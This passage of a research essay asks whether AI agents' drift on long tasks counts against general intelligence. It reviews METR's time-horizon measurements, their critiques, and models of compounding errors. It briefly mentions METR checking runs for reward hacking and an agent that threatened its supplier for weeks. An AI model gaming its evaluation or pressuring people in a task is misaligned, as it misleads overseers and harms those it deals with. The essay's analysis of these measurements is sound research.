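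A commenter on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, similarly compared language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder often caused by heavy drinking. He argued that such deficits don't rule out general intelligence.

Molaison is a good counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires the ability to pursue a goal for a week. But he lacked memory, which is one aid to pursuing a goal, and he worked hard to hold on to his goal while he could. The frontal-lobe patients remembered what they had to do and still didn't do it, so his case can't show that their problem had nothing to do with intelligence. A model that fails because a summary left out its instructions is more like Molaison, and better notes might be enough to help it. A model that has its instructions in view but spends all day on one small part of the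 job is more like the frontal-lobe patients.

People who call someone with amnesia intelligent mean that the person reasons well, not that the person could run a company or even live alone. Many discussions of AGI are about the competence to do such things. An employer deciding whether an AI could replace a project manager would need to know more than that it was as clever as Molaison.

Another way to resist premise 3 is to distinguish having an ability from displaying it. A bored student may fail an exam he could have passed. Perhaps models that wander off task can pursue long goals but don't. Burnell and colleagues make a related distinction between what a system can do and what it tends to do, and their ten faculties cover only what it can do. Morris and colleagues similarly want to count what a system has shown it can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that.

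This distinction is useful only if something would count as lacking the ability. A reasonable test is whether the behaviour appears once the obstacle is gone. The pianist plays when someone brings a piano. The frontal-lobe patients were motivated, understood the instructions and could do every part of the job, but still failed on two different tests. It makes more sense to say that they lacked an ability than that they had one they never showed. By this standard, the evidence on models is mixed. In the trading simulation, drift nearly disappeared when the instructions stressed that the agent had only one goal, which suggests that those agents could keep to it. The agents on the first Fermat project recovered only with the help of a new platform, so they seem more likely to have lacked part of the ability.

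Others might say that persistence is a trait of character rather than intelligence, since plenty of clever people never finish anything. In *Grit*, Duckworth, Peterson and colleagues (2007) measured perseverance and passion for long-term goals with a questionnaire. People with higher scores did not generally have higher IQs, but they did tend to be more conscientious. If persistence has little to do with intelligence in people, it seems unfair to make it a requirement for general intelligence in machines.

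The frontal-lobe patients show that this argument applies to fewer cases than it seems to. If anything, they persisted too long with whatever they were doing, because they couldn't tell when it was time to move on. Revising plans and repairing mistakes take judgment as well as willpower. A model that stops because it seems to have lost interest may have a problem of character, if a model can have one, but a lack of persistence can't explain why a model would threaten its supplier for weeks over goods that are already in storage.

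The argument does apply to some of the agents in the previous sections. An agent that pauses for 40 hours when it could have kept working may lack initiative. That could make it a poor employee without making it less intelligent, just as we wouldn't think a mathematician less intelligent for being lazy.

### Who has used the argument

Well-known critics tend to name something that models lack and say that general intelligence requires it, or that the lack is an obstacle to general intelligence. Few of them state the objection as three premises and a conclusion.

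The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has focused on continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience on the job. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, he wrote in June 2025 that its absence was a "huge huge problem" and a major bottleneck to truly general intelligence, and he didn't expect a solution within a few years. In the same essay, he compared a language model to a saxophone student who gets one attempt. After a mistake, the teacher sends the student away and gives the next one written notes on what went wrong, but no student ever learns to play, however good the notes are. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with Patel about continual learning, while Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more optimistic. Patel was still making the argument in December 2025.

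Patel's complaint overlaps with premise 3 but isn't the same. An agent could keep to a goal for a year without getting better at the job, or it could learn steadily but keep changing its goals.

Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, argued on Patel's podcast in October 2025 that useful agents would take about a decade of work, partly because models couldn't remember what people told them. By February 2026 he had changed his mind about at least part of this, writing that programming agents had started to work properly around December and that newer models were more coherent over long tasks.

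Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is closer to the objection. In February 2026 he named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency as requirements for AGI that current systems still lacked. He expects researchers to solve these problems, so his view is compatible with rapid progress.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argue in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant robust performance in many environments, reliable behaviour in new situations and autonomous pursuit of goals. They write that current models fall short because they "lack persistent goals, struggle with long-horizon reasoning" and depend on people to set their tasks, judge the results and correct them. They consider these limitations central.

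Some of this is now out of date. The 1,000 agents in the second Fermat run corrected their own work, although people had supplied the milestones, and vending-machine agents now pursue a single goal for a simulated year. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would probably reply that neither task was new enough. That is a fair point about generality, but it is a different claim from saying that models can't keep to a goal.

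They also argue that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence, because very different processes can produce the same behaviour. If so, even a model that completed a year-long project wouldn't satisfy them, and growing task horizons could never fully answer their objection. They can consistently count failure on long tasks as evidence against general intelligence while holding that success proves little.

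### The reply in *Nature*

Quattrociocchi and colleagues were responding to *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a comment in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego. The four conclude that language models are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards.

Their argument starts from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They then ask people to apply the same standards to machines as to one another. According to Johnson's article for the university, they say general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like mind or superhuman abilities. No individual person meets all of these conditions.

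They sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and ordinary conversation, the second is expert achievements such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving, and the third is revolutionary discoveries. They hold that the leading models have reached the first two, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

The reply's discussion of autonomy bears most directly on premise 3. Chen, Belkin and their co-authors grant that models don't form their own goals and usually act only when someone gives them a task, but they deny that intelligence requires autonomy. In a passage quoted at Daily Nous, they compare models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked, which they say would be intelligent even if it never started anything. They add that autonomy matters for moral responsibility,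 which is a separate question.

The oracle comparison is convincing about starting goals but hardly addresses keeping to them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed by losing track of the vending-machine business it was already running. An oracle never faces this problem, because each answer completes its task. A commenter at Daily Nous found the reply too brief for a similar reason. He suggested that a generally intelligent system must be able to carry knowledge from one field to another, form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively.

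Their own definition makes the omission more serious. If general intelligence means being able to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do, it ought to include managing a warehouse for a month or writing a dissertation. The evidence in the second tier comes mostly from shorter tasks, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, which gives entrants two sessions of four and a half hours. Good results there show that a model can reason at a high level for several hours.

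One promising reply is that many people would fail at month-long projects too. Most adults couldn't found a successful start-up, and that doesn't show that they lack general intelligence. This is a good reason not to require success at the hardest long projects, but it doesn't excuse failure at ordinary ones. Nearly every adult with a job can remember on Thursday what their manager asked for on Monday, so a model that couldn't do this, even with a notebook, would lack something that people normally have.

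The four researchers' conclusion is easier to defend on this point now than when their comment appeared in February 2026, because the successors to the models they had in mind are better at long tasks. The conclusion never depended on those models' weaknesses persisting, and the argument about oracles is still irrelevant.

### Necessary for, part of, or evidence of

"Sustained goal pursuit matters for general intelligence" can mean three different things, and the objection needs the most demanding of them.

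Molaison is a counterexample to the claim that general intelligence requires sustained goal pursuit if general intelligence means the quality of mind we recognise in other people. He is not a counterexample if it means being able to do most of the work that skilled adults do, because he couldn't have done that work. Sustained goal pursuit is clearly necessary in this second sense, since so much skilled work takes longer than a day and depends on what happened before. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends partly on which meaning its conclusion uses. It can show that a model with this weakness can't take over most skilled work, but not that the model is unintelligent.

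If sustained goal pursuit is only one part of general intelligence, a model without it has a gap, as a person with no sense of direction does, and is less generally capable than it would otherwise be. The frontal-lobe patients fit this description well. They were intelligent but had lost a part of normal intelligence, and they had trouble shopping despite their high IQ scores. The work on goal neglect and the framework by Burnell and colleagues also support this reading. How much the gap reduces a model's general capability depends on how one weighs the parts, and no one has found a way to settle the weights.

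Finally, success or failure at long tasks may be *evidence* of general intelligence without being any part of it, as a cough is evidence of a cold. Suppose that 90% of generally intelligent systems would complete a certain week-long task, and so would 30% of other systems. Someone who starts out undecided, at 50%, should respond to a failure as follows:

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 12.5%

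A success would raise the probability only to 75%. With these made-up figures, failure is stronger evidence than success, because a narrow system might complete the task by following a routine. For a harder task, such as founding a start-up, perhaps only 40% of generally intelligent systems would succeed, and 5% of other systems. A failure would then lower the probability only to about 39%, while a success would raise it to about 89%.

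Premise 3 is well supported if it means that sustained goal pursuit is one part of general intelligence. If it means that general intelligence requires sustained goal pursuit, it is true of general capability at work but not of intelligence in the everyday sense. If it means that losing coherence over a long task is evidence against general intelligence, it depends on how often capable people complete the same task, which researchers can measure.

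## What a task horizon measures

METR estimates task horizons by having people and AI agents attempt the same tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model might finish longer tasks because it has become more coherent or because it has become a better programmer. Longer horizons answer the objection that models lose coherence over long tasks only if the cause is greater coherence.

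### From human times to a horizon

METR first times people on its tasks. According to its methods page, it hires professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. About four people attempt a typical task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task's length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. If nobody succeeds or nobody tries, someone with relevant expertise estimates the length.

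METR then runs the agent on every task, six times in its current procedure, with a limit on time and tokens. Each run counts as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon (the length at which the chance of success is one half) and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and β that make the observed results most likely, and gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

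Suppose METR had only three tasks. An agent succeeds in five of six runs at a task of 30 minutes, three of six at a task of two hours and one of six at a task of eight hours. A curve with *h* = 2 hours and β ≈ 1.16 passes through all three results, so the 50% horizon is two hours. For the 80% horizon, the term (t/h)^β has to equal 1/4, because an 80% success rate means one failure for every four successes:

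2 hours × (1/4)^(1/1.16) ≈ 36 minutes

Before fitting the curve, METR checks the runs for reward hacking. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them and decide whether to change the score. In the example, the reviewers might reject the single success on the eight-hour task. The 50% horizon would then fall from 120 minutes to about 95. The 80% horizon would rise from 36 minutes to about 43, despite the lost success, because the best-fitting curve would be steeper. One run matters much less in practice because METR has more than 200 tasks. But few of those tasks are long, and the long ones largely determine the horizons of the best models.

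### Difficulty, not running time

A task horizon is measured in the hours a human expert would need. Agents usually need less time, which METR attributes largely to their taking fewer actions. An agent can often write a program in one go that a person would build up gradually, and it needs to look up less. If an agent completes a 12-hour task in forty actions, it has had to stay coherent for forty actions, which may be much easier than staying coherent for 12 hours.

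METR also excludes long tasks that consist of many short ones. It counts solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. Finding a few facts in ten million words of text is excluded for the same reason. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Tasks like this need coherence, because an agent that forgets a failed fix will probably try it again.

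METR's tasks require less knowledge of earlier work than most jobs do. METR designs them so that someone new to the project can do them, which means an agent doesn't have to remember, for example, what a customer asked for last month. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer, rather than by someone who knows the project well. It also scores its tasks for sixteen kinds of "messiness", or ways in which real work is untidy. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the average task scores 3.2 out of 16 and none scores above 8.

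### The trend

METR originally found that the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time depends on which tasks METR uses and, even more, on the trend's start date.

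| Trend starts in | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling every 196 days is less than fourfold growth per year, while doubling every 89 days is about seventeenfold. The two figures for 2019 agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. With the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made growth since 2023 look faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two sets of tasks measure slightly different things.

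The additional long tasks did make the estimates more precise. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But models soon outgrew the new tasks too. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours and 59 minutes, with an interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is so high because METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and therefore little evidence of where the model would start to fail. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

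The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues addresses this problem with tasks that METR expects to take people far longer. It reports a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days), which is between the January figures for trends starting in 2023 and 2024. Growth has stayed fast, but this figure is not evidence that it has sped up further since January.

Task horizons have grown faster than forecasters expected. Early in 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By November, the best models had reached about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

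### The human times

The human times are probably the weakest part of the method, and Nathan Witkin criticised them in *Against the METR Graph* (2026). Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks have no valid measured time. METR measured times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the other 26.

In a March 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry checked estimates of task length against measured times for tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could easily be a four-hour task. These errors don't simply cancel out, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up among the longest. Barry's rough correction lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, but it is so uncertain that the right correction might be close to zero.

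Other errors make tasks look shorter than they are. METR leaves out failed human attempts, so if two people finish a task in four hours and two others give up after ten, the task's recorded length is four hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on the forum LessWrong in late November, finds that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Still, METR believes its times are probably too long overall, because the people it hires know less about each task than professionals doing similar work in their own jobs.

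Nobody knows the combined effect of these errors, so the horizons in hours are not very reliable. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as individual experts differ from one another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time is much more robust, and changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. This is expected, because if every task took half as long as recorded, every model's horizon would halve and the rate of growth would stay the same.

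An error that affects long tasks more than short ones could still change the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, who would have finished sooner than a typical expert. METR would then have underestimated the length of those tasks and the horizons of the newest models, and horizons would have grown even faster than it reports.

### The curve and the choice of tasks

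METR's horizon also depends on the shape of the curve. Barry took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. As in the example with three tasks, occasional failures on very easy tasks make the curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures allows a steeper curve, which gives a shorter horizon.

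The same shallow curve explains why the model's 80% horizon was much shorter, at about 70 minutes. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure also mistakenly included a penalty that made the curves too shallow. When METR removed it, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

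Barry replies that reasonable alternatives mostly stay within METR's published confidence intervals, which are very wide, and that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of METR's set.

A model might do well on public tasks because it saw their solutions during training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Claude Opus 4.6 on any of them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks responsible for most of the difference. Those tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, of which METR uses five. Claude Opus 4.5 failed every run of one problem, while Opus 4.6 passed every run. On another, the success rate rose from 25% to 100%. The RE-Bench problems mainly involve optimisation,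 such as making a program run faster, and Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation in general. So a large part of its lead came from being good at one type of problem.

The set-up seems to matter less. When METR moved from its own testing software to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's program, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse with Inspect, and GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6. The other three showed no clear difference. For premise 2, this is a small piece of evidence that a change of set-up can affect how well models do on longer tasks. But the difference is tiny compared with the growth in horizons from a few minutes to many hours.

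### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

On METR's chart, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two rises represent the same amount of progress. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student from which students answered which questions correctly. They treated 26 AI systems as the students and METR's 228 tasks as the questions.

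METR's method assumes that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian found that this is roughly true for most lengths, but that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method did.

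This is a good reason to distrust some of the early growth, because the affected models, from around the time of GPT-4, had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. It gives little reason to distrust more recent growth, because the different curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the rescaled results were almost identical to METR's chart. Their more troubling point is that nobody knows how difficulty changes beyond a day of human time. It may level off again, in which case a model could go from a two-day horizon to a two-week one with little improvement, or it may rise sharply. The new tasks in the November update are long enough for this to matter, and most of their human times are estimates.

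Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all measures of this kind. To say that AI is improving exponentially, or that one model is a big leap over another, people need a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius represents the same rise in temperature. He argues that no such scale exists for AI capability. Benchmark scores and horizons are related to capability, but equal increases in them may reflect different amounts of improvement.

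*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) offers a simple model that shows how this can happen. Suppose a task consists of *n* independent steps, the agent gets each step wrong with probability ε, and a single error ruins the task. The agent then has an even chance of finishing a task of this length:

n ≈ 0.69/ε

Raising the agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps it can manage from about 69 to about 693. The same improvement is tenfold when measured by horizon and 0.9 percentage points when measured by accuracy.

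Lewis's argument is strong against claims that AI becomes twice as capable every few months. It is much weaker against the reply to the objection, which only needs newer models to complete long tasks that older models could not. Showing this requires ranking tasks and models, but not measuring the distances between them. Someone who wants to know whether an agent can finish a long job also has good reason to count the steps it can complete before failing, even if the underlying improvement looks small on another scale.

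A bigger problem for the reply is that human time does not predict success equally well in every field. It predicts success well on METR's software tasks. But as Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR itself found only a weak relationship on video-understanding tasks, and Mertens and colleagues (2026) found the same across a wide range of tasks from ordinary jobs. Where the relationship is weak, a long horizon mostly reflects which tasks the researchers happened to include.

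METR agrees with much of this criticism. It says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a day of any professional's work, and it expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. It reports similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting points. Whether the recent acceleration extends beyond software is less clear. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds it mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can therefore train models more easily.

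Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap between METR's tasks and real work. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI, he calculates that the 80%-success horizons based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long as those inside the two companies. The ratios are approximate, because he had no METR measurements for these models and inferred their horizons from a separate index of AI capability. Those inferred horizons would have to be too long by a factor of more than 30 to account for the whole gap.

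### Coherence or skill

Repeated runs of the same task provide a clue about why models fail. Suppose an agent has every skill a task requires, but has a 50% chance of losing the thread at some point. Over six runs, it should usually succeed a few times and fail a few times. The chance that all six runs turn out the same way is:

2 × (1/2)^6 ≈ 3%

GPT-5's results were very different. Its horizon at the time was about two and a quarter hours. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third and failed every time at another third. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 systems. Repeated runs agreed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if success depended only on task length and luck.

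Whether an agent succeeds depends heavily on the particular task, which suggests that many failures come from a missing skill rather than from random lapses of attention. But an agent can also lose coherence in the same way every time. In the vending-machine simulation, different models repeatedly made the same mistake of expecting a delivery too early. A similar trap in the first hour of a programming task might cause every run to fail, and METR would record six failures, just as it would if the agent lacked a necessary skill.

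The fall in success on longer tasks doesn't separate the two explanations either. A task that takes an expert eight hours has more steps than a 30-minute task, but its steps may also be harder. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains that data like METR's show only the combined effect. An agent that gets worse as it goes along can produce the same curve as one that meets harder problems in longer tasks. To tell them apart, researchers have to make a task longer while keeping its steps the same. The paper did something like this with artificial tasks, and steps that a model could otherwise do became harder inside a longer task. This is evidence that length by itself causes some failures, but it comes from that experiment and not from METR's horizons.

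Skill can also make up for a lack of coherence. A better programmer makes fewer mistakes, so has fewer repairs to keep track of. If Claude Opus 4.6 solved in 50 actions what took an older model 500, it could have a longer horizon without being any better at keeping to a plan over 500 actions. METR's published horizons don't include the number of actions the agents took, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

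Successes are more informative about coherence than failures are. An agent that debugs a complicated system, in a task that couldn't easily be split up, must have kept track of its goal and its earlier attempts throughout. The claim that language models can't stay coherent through any substantial project is therefore false of the models that reliably complete METR's longer tasks. Failures at those tasks are weak evidence for premise 1, since the model may have lacked a skill rather than coherence.

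The growth of the horizon is harder to interpret than its level. When the leading horizon rose from five hours to twelve, coherence may have improved, or Opus 4.5 may already have been coherent enough for the twelve-hour tasks and lacked only the optimisation skills that Opus 4.6 had. Both skill and coherence have probably improved since 2023, but METR's chart doesn't show how much each contributed to the longer horizons. The chart also covers only tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic score, so even a horizon of a working week wouldn't show whether a model could keep to a goal for a week without feedback while customers changed their minds.

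## How success falls as tasks get longer

A task horizon is one point on a curve that shows how often an agent succeeds at tasks of each length. Several researchers have tried to use the rest of the curve to work out why agents fail, though very different causes can produce the same curve. They compare it with the curve that a small, fixed chance of error at each step would produce. If success falls faster than that, agents may be getting worse as they work. If it falls more slowly, they may be repairing their mistakes.

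### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in 2023 that language models are bound to go wrong in long answers because their errors add up. In posts that the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, he takes *e* as the chance that any one token leaves the tree of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with this probability:

(1 − e)^n

The same reasoning applies to an agent's steps. If *e*, the chance of an error at each step, is 1%, the agent completes 37% of tasks with 100 steps but about one in 23,000 tasks with 1,000 steps. LeCun grants that training can reduce *e* but holds that it can't remove the problem. He proposes to stop building models that produce each token from the ones before.

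Success falls much more slowly with task length if the agent repairs its mistakes. If it still goes wrong at 1% of steps but fixes nine in ten errors before they do any damage, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error.

| | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 37% | 0.004% |
| Nine errors in ten repaired | 90% | 37% |

Repairs of this kind make the manageable task ten times as long, but success still falls towards zero, and at 10,000 steps it is back to about 0.005%. An agent that can fix a mistake at any later point does better. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests modelling an agent as moving back and forth between being on track and off track. Say an agent on track has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, and an agent off track has a 10% chance of getting back. At the end of a very long task, it is on track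 with this probability:

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 91%

The length of the task no longer matters, but only if the agent can undo every mistake. If one step in a thousand contains an irreversible mistake, such as deleting the only copy of a file, LeCun's formula applies again with *e* = 0.1%.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, with the same chance of error at every step of every task. Suppose instead that an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and has a 2% chance of error at each step of the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks and 50% of 1,000-step tasks. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) points out in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

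A defender of LeCun could reply that, by definition, a token leaves the tree of correct answers only if no correct answer can follow it, so mistakes that an agent can repair don't count towards *e*. This makes the formula harder to dispute, but it also makes *e* much smaller than the rate at which models make mistakes, possibly so small that the formula rules out very little.

### How often agents recover

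In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked both assumptions on real runs. Annotators looked for the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs by agents that fixed software, operated computers or analysed biological data. The agents ran on models from the Claude, GPT-5, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. After a first mistake, the agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs.

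How often agents recovered from a mistake depended heavily on the kind of work. Programming agents solved the task 72% of the time after a mistake, although they overlooked the mistake itself in 76% of cases. They noticed problems from failing tests and error messages that they would otherwise have missed. Agents operating a computer usually noticed that something was wrong but recovered only 19% of the time, because they got less useful feedback. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their own mistake in only about one run in seven.

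These rates greatly change the result of LeCun's calculation. An agent with a 1% chance of making its first mistake at each step completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time. Recovering in 72% of the other runs would raise its overall success rate to 82%, while recovering in only 19% of them would raise it to 49%. The true repair rate for small slips is probably higher than either figure, because the annotators counted only mistakes that took the agent away from any path to a solution.

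Errors were far from independent. A programming agent got the next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For agents operating computers, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. This clustering leaves more runs without any errors. At the programming agents' rates, about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. If those errors were spread at random, 25% of runs of 28 steps (the average for these tasks) would contain none. With clustering, 43% would.

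When mistakes cluster, however, an agent that has already made one is more likely to make more. The share of mistakes that were new, rather than consequences of earlier ones, fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last, which is the pattern of compounding errors. Rahman and colleagues also found that agents under all four scaffolds they examined tended to miss their first mistake, carry on and fail, which gives premise 2 some support.

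Better models may not recover from their mistakes more easily. *The Horizon Gap* reports that, without outside feedback, models don't reliably improve their reasoning by checking it and sometimes make it worse. It also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, which are harder for them to find. If so, *e* could keep shrinking while the share of errors that agents repair stays the same or falls.

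### Errors that lead to more errors

When an agent fails two steps in a row, the first failure might have made the second more likely, or both steps might have failed because the task is hard. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change the agent's history while keeping the task the same.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, it is given a word and has to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models did the first turn almost perfectly. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. At a constant error rate, it would have had to get at least 4.5% of turns wrong, which is higher than its error rate on the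 first turn, so its errors must have become more frequent as the task went on.

The researchers then replaced each model's earlier answers with their own, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the earlier answers were all correct, the largest models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still almost perfect, so a long history alone did little to reduce their accuracy. But the more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models became, and larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, in which models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, since a series of mistakes is most likely to be followed by another.

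Models that reason before answering did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. This may be because their training rewarded correct results rather than likely continuations, or because they worked out each turn without looking back at earlier answers. Telling models to check their earlier work was less effective. It helped some at first but used up their context windows sooner, and reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

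Reasoning also allowed models to do many more steps in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers in one turn. With reasoning, GPT-5 added 2,176 at a success rate of about 80%, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. On LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to one error in about 9,750 steps.

It is less clear that newer models escape self-conditioning when they work as agents. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, tested Qwen3-8B on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. They paused the agent partway through a task and added failed actions and error messages to its history, without changing the simulated house or the number of actions the agent had left. Three failed actions lowered its success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points. Neutral text of the same length lowered it by nearly 6, so about two thirds of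 the drop came from the added length. The errors themselves lowered it by another 2 to 4 points, depending on the version of the experiment.

Removing one failed action from the history raised the success rate by 2 to 2.5 points, and removing two raised it by 14 to 20 points, though in a different set of runs. But the record of a failure is also useful. In the looping experiments described earlier, the same model repeated a call far more often when the record of that call was missing.

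Stronger models also do worse in runs that contain errors. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.1 succeeded in 80.5% of runs without a failed action and 33.3% of runs with one, but harder tasks probably caused both the failed actions and the lower success rate. Neither team edited the history of a leading 2026 model, so the best evidence that newer models don't self-condition still comes from an experiment in which models added up numbers.

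### The half-life model and Hamilton's correction

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, applied a version of LeCun's formula to METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes a constant hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far. An agent with a constant hazard rate has a half-life, like a radioactive atom:

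S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Here *S(t)* is the chance of success at a task of length *t*, and *T* is the agent's 50% horizon. Both lengths are in human working time, as in METR's measure. An agent with a one-day horizon has a 50% chance of doing Monday's work and a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord found that this curve fitted the AI agents' results about as well as METR's more complicated one. He took this as a sign that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

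People's results didn't fit the half-life model. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time at tasks of 12 hours. Ord compares the second figure with a prediction of 6.25%, but that prediction halves the success rate each time the task doubles in length. A constant hazard rate halves it with every extra hour and a half, which gives 0.4% at 12 hours. People therefore exceeded the model's prediction by much more than Ord's essay suggests.

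Hamilton (2026) then fitted a curve with one more parameter, *k*, which lets the hazard rate change:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

Statisticians call this a Weibull curve. When *k* is 1, the curve is the same as Ord's. The hazard rate falls as tasks get longer if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and put the typical value for models at about 0.6.

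Suppose three workers have the same 50% horizon but different values of *k*. This is how often each would succeed:

| Task length | k = 1 (half-life model) | k = 0.6 (models) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
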